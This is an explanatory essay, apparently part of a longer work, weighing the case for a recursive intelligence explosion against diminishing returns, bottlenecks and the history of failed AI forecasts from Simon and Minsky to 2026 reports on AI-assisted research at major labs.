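The size of each improvement matters as much as the time it takes. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, on some scale where that makes sense, it takes 49 redesigns to reach a hundred times the starting level. At two years each, that is 98 years. If the first takes two years and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, it is less than four. But if the improvements also shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, even infinitely many redesigns in those four years would raise intelligence only about 21 per cent above the starting level,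 well short of superintelligence.

Chalmers points out that speed could partly compensate. A machine that stopped 21 per cent above us but ran a thousand times faster would do a great deal of work. But this would be what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and his reason for expecting an unforeseeable future applies mainly to strong superhumanity.

### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

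*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the fullest philosophical case that the improvements would shrink. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad starts with the amount of growth involved. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which most people would call spectacular. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth of this kind has appeared in data before and then stopped. In 1960, a well-known paper fitted such a curve to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the forecasters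 Thorstad cites expect it to level off at around eleven billion.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that smarter researchers would not escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

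The chip figure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it appears. An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. The chip industry had to bring in the extra researchers and money from outside, whereas in an intelligence explosion the improved machines would do the research. If each doubling of the machines' ability also doubled the amount of research they did, the next doubling would need 1.15 times as much work but have twice the effort available, so it would take 1.15/2, or a little under six-tenths, as long. Starting with a doubling that takes two years, the process would run away in less than five. Diminishing returns would prevent this only if difficulty grew faster than the research effort.

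Thorstad disputes this too, because he doubts that better hardware brings a proportionate gain in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, researchers have applied exponentially more computing and got only linear gains. If each tenfold increase in hardware adds only the same amount of ability, machines do not double their research ability each time the hardware doubles, and the calculation in the last paragraph fails. Twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of a machine researcher, but two researchers seldom make discoveries twice as fast as one.

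Chalmers's positive case for proportionality is weak by comparison. He observes that the small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both points seem right, but Thorstad does not show that machines would stop near the human level. He allows that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He is arguing against the prospect of machines that are orders of magnitude beyond us.

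### The slowest step

A process with many stages can go no faster than its slowest stage allows. If machines do nine-tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole job is only ten times faster. Thorstad gives physical examples of slow stages: mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own research in its September report, saying that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks they cannot do will take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the work goes. Computing power for experiments may also matter more as other obstacles disappear.

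One example is AlphaEvolve, a program that Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, built to search for better algorithms. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the small matrix-multiplication programs used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. These figures imply that the program took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent.

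Bottlenecks rule out an infinite explosion, but not necessarily a very fast one. Suppose that, in the top row of the table, three months of every redesign are spent on manufacturing and experiments that nobody can hurry, while the thinking time still halves each time. The first ten redesigns then take six years instead of four, and after that a new generation arrives about every three months. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability grows sixteenfold every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, which never becomes infinite, but the difference would probably not matter to people living through it.

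How quickly machines could improve themselves depends on how long the slowest step takes, which varies with what they are improving. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a better training algorithm needs only enough computing to test it. This is one reason people who expect a fast intelligence explosion now talk more about software than about chips.

### Intelligence as a single quantity

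The argument treats intelligence as something that a machine can have 10 per cent more of. Many psychologists believe that a general factor lies behind people's different mental abilities. But critics reply that even if this is true of people, there is no reason why a machine's abilities should rise and fall together.

Chalmers shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. The argument also needs other abilities that people care about, such as doing science, to increase along with it. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability depends on it closely enough, scientific ability explodes too. The connection can be indirect, since a system that is excellent at programming but poor at science may still be able to build one that is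 good at science.

This is an improvement, but it replaces one assumption with two factual claims that need checking. A machine might keep getting better at programming without ever learning to judge which scientific questions are worth asking. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and leaves it open.

The choice of units also causes difficulty for both sides. Chalmers admits that if intelligence explodes on one scale, it will almost certainly fail to explode on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Thorstad reports steady growth in chess performance, measured in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so steady growth in points is exponential growth in odds. Since neither description is the true one, it is safer to ask how long machines take to go from one definite achievement to the next, and how much of the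 work they do themselves.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI companies now publish some figures on recursive self-improvement. They usually use the term in a weak sense, in which AI helps people build the next AI. Good's argument depends on the strong sense, in which AI builds the next AI alone.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, gives the most detailed figures. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now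 complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds estimates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. These were real tasks that researchers handed over, not a fixed test, so some of the rise could come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Good's argument depends more on where the ideas come from than on how many tasks the agents finish. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers who handled the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well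 only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their central ideas. Even this limited change is fast for two months, but the evidence for it is a handful of recollections.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that agents required to succeed 80 per cent of the time can manage tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, far less than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. This is compatible with 46 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours, since agents fail more often as tasks get longer. A 46 per cent success rate is very useful when a person is there to discard the failures, but if nobody is checking, a project of five such tasks in a row succeeds about one time in fifty.

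All of this concerns the work that goes into research. The explosion is a claim about what comes out, and the three companies' figures for that differ:

| Company | Earlier rate of improvement | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own trend before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month | 0.118 points a month since April 2026 | 1.3, not statistically significant |
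| OpenAI | 14 points a year (an outside estimate of the trend since late 2024) | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |

Each company uses its own index of test scores, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. The OpenAI figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

Anthropic's ratio, the one that has alarmed people, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one, that most of the acceleration was due to AI, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate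 of AI's share of the acceleration as about 80 per cent, and its range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that publishing the evidence would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

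Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. But even if those guesses were several times too high, the company as a whole sped up much less than its employees thought they had, as one would expect if the work has slow steps that the agents don't help with.

According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models already helping to create their successors. But DeepMind's safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, published at about the same time, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88 per cent of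 the changes. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing. Both Brin and the report can be right, because Gemini can help build the next Gemini without making the work much faster.

*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by late November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. *Gemini* (GoogleWatchBlog, 2026) reports that agents now control part of Gemini's computing budget and use it to run experiments unaided, but that no automatic process still exists for producing the next version.

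These figures are clear evidence of acceleration at Anthropic and doubtful evidence of it elsewhere. They do not show runaway acceleration, because a year of data would look the same if a company had adopted a much better tool, sped up once, and then carried on at the new pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR had little confidence in that finding, which covers only the next 12 months.

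The halving calculation suggests a way to test for a runaway. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate. In a runaway like the one in the table's top row, the same amount of progress would next take six months, until about April 2027, and then three months. If the next round takes another full year, AI has made research faster by a fixed factor. Outsiders will need the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models to tell which is happening. Zvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no other change of pace.

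## The view that this is old hype again, and the view that the comparison misleads

More than thirty years ago, Charles Platt remarked to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The claims now go back more than sixty years, and Vinge's predicted window for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

Platt's remark contains the most common argument against the singularity, which has two premises:

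1. Since the 1950s, people have predicted that machines would soon match or surpass human intelligence, and the dates they gave have passed without it happening.
2. The present prediction is of the same kind.

One argument is that the AI predictions of the 1970s and 1980s failed, so we should expect the prediction of a singularity to fail too. Most people reason this way about a builder who has missed every deadline. The argument can't prove anything about the new prediction, but it is attractive because someone who can't judge technical claims about brains or computers can still judge the people who make them.

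*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much older example than any of Platt's. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to human thought and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was not thinking of computers, so the failure of his prediction is evidence against extending growth curves rather than against AI.

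### An old name for new machines

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks that much of today's confidence comes from the name "artificial intelligence", which he treats as a brand in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. The computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas seem exciting, but in the 2020s it attached an old name to new technology. Researchers who worked on neural networks had called their field machine learning or deep learning, and many of them associated "AI" with a long list of failures. Haigh thinks the old name returned because everyone has met artificial intelligence in films and novels. People who warn that artificial intelligence will kill us all can rely on their audience having seen a Terminator film, but they would have to explain how if they said the same of large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

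After the early predictions failed, textbook writers stopped promising human-like machines. A 1977 textbook said the field's aims were to make computers more useful and to understand what makes intelligence possible. The old goal later returned with the old name, in talk of AGI. Haigh compares Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk. According to Haigh, Simon predicted in 1960 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within a decade. Altman said in 2024 that he expected it in four or five years, and Musk expected it in one or two.

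The comparison is broadly fair, but Simon's best-known forecast of that year was milder than this. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He also expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start. She points out that John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label for their 1955 Dartmouth proposal. It had to cover topics as different as programming languages and neural networks, appeal to a funder, and set the group apart from cybernetics, a neighbouring field associated with Norbert Wiener. Bender says that the term has never referred to a coherent set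 of technologies, and that applying it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match faces and write text creates the illusion of one machine that can learn anything. In her view these are separate systems, each built for its purpose. That is true of protein prediction and face matching, but less clearly true of the leading language models, since a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

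If Bender is right that "AI" is only a label for unrelated technologies, then the failure of expert systems in the 1980s is no more evidence about neural networks than the failure of airships was about aeroplanes. Haigh and Bender can reply that the overselling is what repeats, and Bender notes that people blame it for the AI winters. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion of the argument from history. A record of overselling is a reason to distrust the dates that sellers predict, but it leaves open what the machines will eventually do.

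### The comparison with religion

Many critics say that belief in the singularity resembles a religion. Haigh finds a quasi-religious tone in the whole discussion and cites the journalist John Herrman, who compared the factions at OpenAI to denominations within one church. The factions disagree fiercely about what should happen, but all believe their work will be the most significant in the world. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative".

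Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, calls belief in the singularity a "techno religion". In his comparison, the superhuman machine takes the place of God, and believers hope to live for ever by copying their minds into a computer. Some even expect this salvation in 2029.

These critics can point to many of Kurzweil's own statements. Fisher and Severini report that he calls the Singularity our destiny and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

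An idea can resemble a religion and still be true, so it is more useful to ask whether its believers would accept any evidence against it. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not explain how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might suppose that it could run forever without charging or turn lead into gold. Brooks says that people who argue about superintelligence are in the same position. When he raises doubts, they tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, and no observation could refute that.

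This complaint is fair about some believers, but it doesn't describe Vinge well, who gave dates and said what failure would look like, or Chalmers, who set out his premises one at a time so that people could attack them. Vinge also expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" until hardware matched the brain. By most estimates it now has, so weak hardware, the excuse for the early failures, can no longer explain new ones.

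The psychologist Steven Pinker made a simpler objection in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. As a child he had heard about domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them arrived. In *Singular Simplicity*, part of the same magazine's special report on the singularity, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) suggested that the story is so bold that people forget to disbelieve it. Both objections could hold even if thinking machines are possible. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker calls AI "an existence proof of one of the great ideas in human history".

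### Why people keep making the same mistake

Brooks believes that people overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s, and again in 2017, when he was writing. He attributes this to seven errors, two of which mostly explain why it kept happening.

One is what he calls "exponentialism". When he was raising money for his laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing about $400 had. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year, reaching 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod of 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because people stopped paying for more space once they could carry all their music.

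Growth can also stop at a physical limit, or it may never have been exponential. Brooks thinks the latter is true of AI. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed, and nobody foresaw when it would. He calls it "an isolated event" and says that there is no law for predicting how often such events happen. "Isolated" now looks like a poor description, since large advances have continued for nine years, but he may still be right that nobody can predict when they will come.

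Sceptics can also rely too heavily on curves. Fisher and Severini discuss Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book and became one of his main opponents. Modis holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Until growth starts to slow, the same data fit both an S-curve and an exponential, so a good fit can't show which is right.

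The other error is to infer general competence from a single performance. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, you assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people can't eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without any of this related knowledge.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* gives an example from the second wave. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When the editor of that article asked him in 1998 how the prediction had held up, he laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." He explained that a program for one specialised task, such as chess, can't easily be adapted to another.

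Brooks's warning has held up better than his examples. Chatbots can now answer his Frisbee questions. He also wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, but AI now writes most of the new code at some large companies. People can still read too much into a machine's good performance, even as machines improve, but critics who make this point need new examples every few years.

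### Forecasts that came true late

Brooks has also provided some of the best evidence for the other side. In the magazine column *AI*, Brooks (1988) described the cycle of boom and bust and mocked two old forecasts. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, impressed that the computer ENIAC could do 500 multiplications a second, imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962 the Stanford professor Bernard Widrow expected people to teach neural networks in human language instead of programming them.

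When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he admitted that much of this had come true. Machines take dictation and translate, and people ask language models in plain English to write programs. He also admitted exaggerating what Widrow said. But he still thinks both forecasts were unwarranted when they were made. The machines that now translate are about a hundred billion times faster than Berkeley's. Widrow planned a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, and today's language models have more than a billion times as many. Neither man could have known when, or whether, such machines would exist.

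A reader of the 1988 column would have been right to conclude that machines would not be translating within a few years, but wrong to conclude that they never would. A failed forecast is a reason to stop trusting the forecaster and go back to whatever you would have believed without the forecast, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite. The Scientific American column overlooks this when it concludes from decades of disappointment that machines will never equal us, though it calls that conclusion "my guess, and my hope".

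We should expect a string of failed forecasts whether an invention arrives later than people hoped or never arrives, so we can't tell from the failures alone whether the singularity will happen.

Roy Amara, who co-founded a forecasting institute in Palo Alto, turned this pattern into a rule. Amara's law holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks gives the example of GPS. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, repeatedly came close to cancelling the programme, and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Today GPS guides airliners and helps to keep the electricity grid synchronised. Brooks thinks that people are probably underestimating AI's long-run effects in the same way. Although he disputes the predicted dates for human-level AI,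 he believes it is possible in principle and says that he would never have entered the field otherwise.

Amara's law is weak because it does not specify how long the long run is. A believer can use it to excuse any missed deadline, as could people who expected jet packs. Dated predictions avoid this problem, and Brooks has published them since 2018 and graded them every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that he expected the next big thing in AI no earlier than 2023. He was right about the date but did not foresee that it would be language models.

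Brooks bases his predicted dates on the observation that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, while most forecasters assume they move together. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* puts the first stage alone, from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, at ten to twenty years. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

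### Whether past optimism should lower today's forecasts

In 2016, Muehlhauser examined this question by reading several histories of AI and looking up the original sources of many forecasts. He was left with doubts about how much the record proves.

He found that only one of the two waves of hype, which ran from 1956 to about 1973, was mainly about human-level AI. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that could do one narrow job profitably, and few experts then discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If he is right, people who say that the singularity has failed twice are wrong about the second failure. The hype did fail both times, so the record is a better guide to whether investors will be disappointed than to whether human-level AI will arrive.

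He also tried to work out what he would have believed in the 1960s. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he thinks he might well have come to share their view. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon said in 1961 that computers were poor at recognising patterns and making judgments, and that they might need a quite different design in which, as in today's neural networks, no single component had a job anyone could easily describe.

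Muehlhauser admits that he can't be sure how he would have reacted, since he already knew what happened. But Shannon based his doubts on examining the methods and seeing what they lacked, since in 1961 there was hardly any record of failed promises. Examining today's methods in the same way will probably reveal more about whether today's forecasts are too optimistic than counting old mistakes will.

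### What a long record of failure can prove

Regardless of what anyone promised, researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) calculates how much this record should affect forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. He starts with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

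Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose at the start that every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 2)

There were 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, or about 1.5 per cent. To get the chance for ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each one:

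65/66 × 66/67 × … × 74/75 = 65/75

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/75, or about 13 per cent. If today's systems don't count as human-level, the same calculation at the end of 2026 gives 1.4 per cent for the next year and 12 per cent for the next ten. By this rule, anyone who promises human-level AI next year needs very good specific evidence, but a one-in-eight chance within a decade is much too high to dismiss.

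The answer depends heavily on when the count starts. These are the chances as they stood at the end of 2020:

| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Next year | Next ten years | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial revolution | 0.5% | 4% | 7% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 1.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 2000 | The brain's computing power becomes affordable | 4.5% | 32% | 43% |

There is a case for starting in 2000, though it may look like a way of excusing the earlier failures. If Moravec was right that the old computers were far too slow, the earlier attempts could not have succeeded.

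Davidson finds severe problems with using Laplace's rule in this way. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, which is more optimistic than Simon. The result also changes with the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 per cent.

Davidson instead starts with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, based on how long ambitious projects usually take. His central value is 1 in 300. After n years of failure the chance becomes 1/(300 + n), so 64 years lower it only from 0.33 to 0.27 per cent a year, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4 per cent. Sixty-four years of failure should not surprise somebody who expected the work to take centuries. Most of the doubt about human-level AI by 2036 therefore comes from the starting estimate,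 and Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against it.

He gets higher figures if he counts effort instead of years, because the number of researchers and the computing power they use are both growing fast, which puts many more trials in the near future. The chance by 2036 is 8 per cent if he counts researchers' work and 15 per cent if he counts computing. His overall estimate is 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

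The starting estimate of whether and when human-level AI will arrive depends on what one compares it with. Davidson lists 11 major advances that scientists and engineers worked towards, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Counting from 1956, that would be 2031, so by this standard AI is not late. Pinker compares it with domed cities and jet packs, and by that standard it will probably never arrive. Both comparisons are reasonable, since human-level AI is both a serious research goal and a staple of science fiction. But Davidson lists only projects that succeeded and Pinker only ideas that failed, so neither sample is fair.

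These figures all leave out how close researchers already are to human-level AI. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from human-level. In 2026 it could make them too low, because the calculation doesn't include what OpenAI's research agents can do.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe human-level AI is on the horizon must justify it by showing that a machine can be intelligent, that the long-term pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They say anyone who is certain of all three is relying on faith in technology. They are right about people who call the singularity inevitable, but someone who thinks it fairly likely has much less to prove.

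They also point out that the belief can help make itself true, because companies and governments that think human-level AI is coming will race to build it first. Disbelief may work the same way. When funders give up on a technology, its slower progress can look like proof that they were right.

Fisher and Severini think such questions may never be fully answerable. That may be true of technology's long-term direction, but the comparison with earlier hype depends largely on facts historians can check, such as what the researchers promised. Predictions change easily in retelling. One account of Simon's 1960 forecast gives ten years, and the other gives twenty.

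Explanations differ for why the earlier promises about AI failed. Moravec blames slow computers, and Shannon suspected that they were the wrong kind of machine. A third explanation is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple version of a problem is a first step towards solving the full one. Muehlhauser found the term in a 1982 *Fortune* article, which warned that AI researchers had often made this mistake.

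The two sides also disagree about whether the same causes still apply. Slow computers and hand-written rules are mostly gone, but the first-step fallacy may remain.

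## What was promised up to the 1970s, and what followed

Most of what AI's founders promised is in print and can be compared with what happened. The most famous promises come from Herbert Simon, a social scientist who took up computing in the 1950s. On 14 November 1957 he gave the banquet speech at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had worked out the content with his colleague Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) explains this arrangement with a line from Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands.

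Simon told his audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the four predictions that Simon made for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
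2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about computer programs.

The first two had plainly failed by 1967, and the other two are hard to judge. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a 1994 interview in which Simon still held that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. He was right about the factor, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech. His claim about theorems was probably too generous, because EQP didn't settle its sixty-year-old conjecture until two years after the interview.

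His optimism had some basis. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with the programmer Clifford Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel's draughts program later beat a former champion of Connecticut. According to one of the histories that Muehlhauser read, many of the founders also believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. To them, a computer chess champion within ten years therefore implied a broader advance in understanding intelligence.

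In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. But in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their chess program in 35 moves.

### What Simon meant by "any work that a man can do"

Simon's twenty-year forecast comes from his 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies. Muehlhauser doubts that the forecast referred to human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

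Langlois quotes Simon's example of this. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Companies will then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees, even though computers are better at both jobs. People can therefore have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Simon's belief that people would stay employed thus doesn't show that he expected machines to be weak.

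Elsewhere in the essay, Simon similarly wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible for machines to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He also thought it would be surprising if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. Later writers who give ten years and those who give twenty are quoting the same essay. Simon predicted something close to human-level AI, but his forecast about employment was much milder.

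He expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace than thinking. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him forecasting that more people would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer would be scientists and executives. His expectation about which work would be harder to replace has proved more accurate than his dates. Computers beat the best chess players and proved new theorems long before any robot could do a plumber's job.

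### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was about as optimistic as Simon but vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016. At a panel discussion in 1961, he thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

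Minsky made a firmer prediction in a 1967 book. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his prediction had failed by the mid-1990s.

The most extreme forecast of the period appeared in Brad Darrach's article in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in "three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach added that other researchers found this a little hopeful and commonly asked for 15 years instead.

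Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. The article deserves little trust in any case. Darrach was writing about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and misspelled its name throughout. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that the team had been changing computers at the time and had never shown him the robot working.

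Minsky later recalled that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's range of a few years to a few centuries. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and the recollection fits badly with the 1967 book. The book is better evidence than the magazine for the claim that Minsky was overconfident, because he wrote it himself.

### Researchers who expected less

Most early AI papers contain no forecast. Optimistic researchers had more reason to publish a predicted date than doubtful ones did, so a collection of old forecasts will make the field look more confident than it was.

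Claude Shannon thought in 1961 that machine intelligence might need a new kind of computer. In 1963 he compared AI research to drilling for oil, with many dry holes and a few gushers. He thought that machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was a distant problem that might never arise. He expected no spectacular results within a decade or two from simulated networks of nerve cells, which then had a few thousand cells at most. But he also warned that technology forecasts tend to be too cautious, because people assume linear growth when the real growth is exponential.

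J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 about partnerships in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop such partnerships and 15 to use them, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Licklider soon became the first head of the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that paid for most American AI research, so the researchers' main sponsor was not counting on human-level AI.

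John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, did not expect it either. At the 1961 panel, he admitted he was no expert on computers, and McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade him to be more hopeful. When Minsky offered to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

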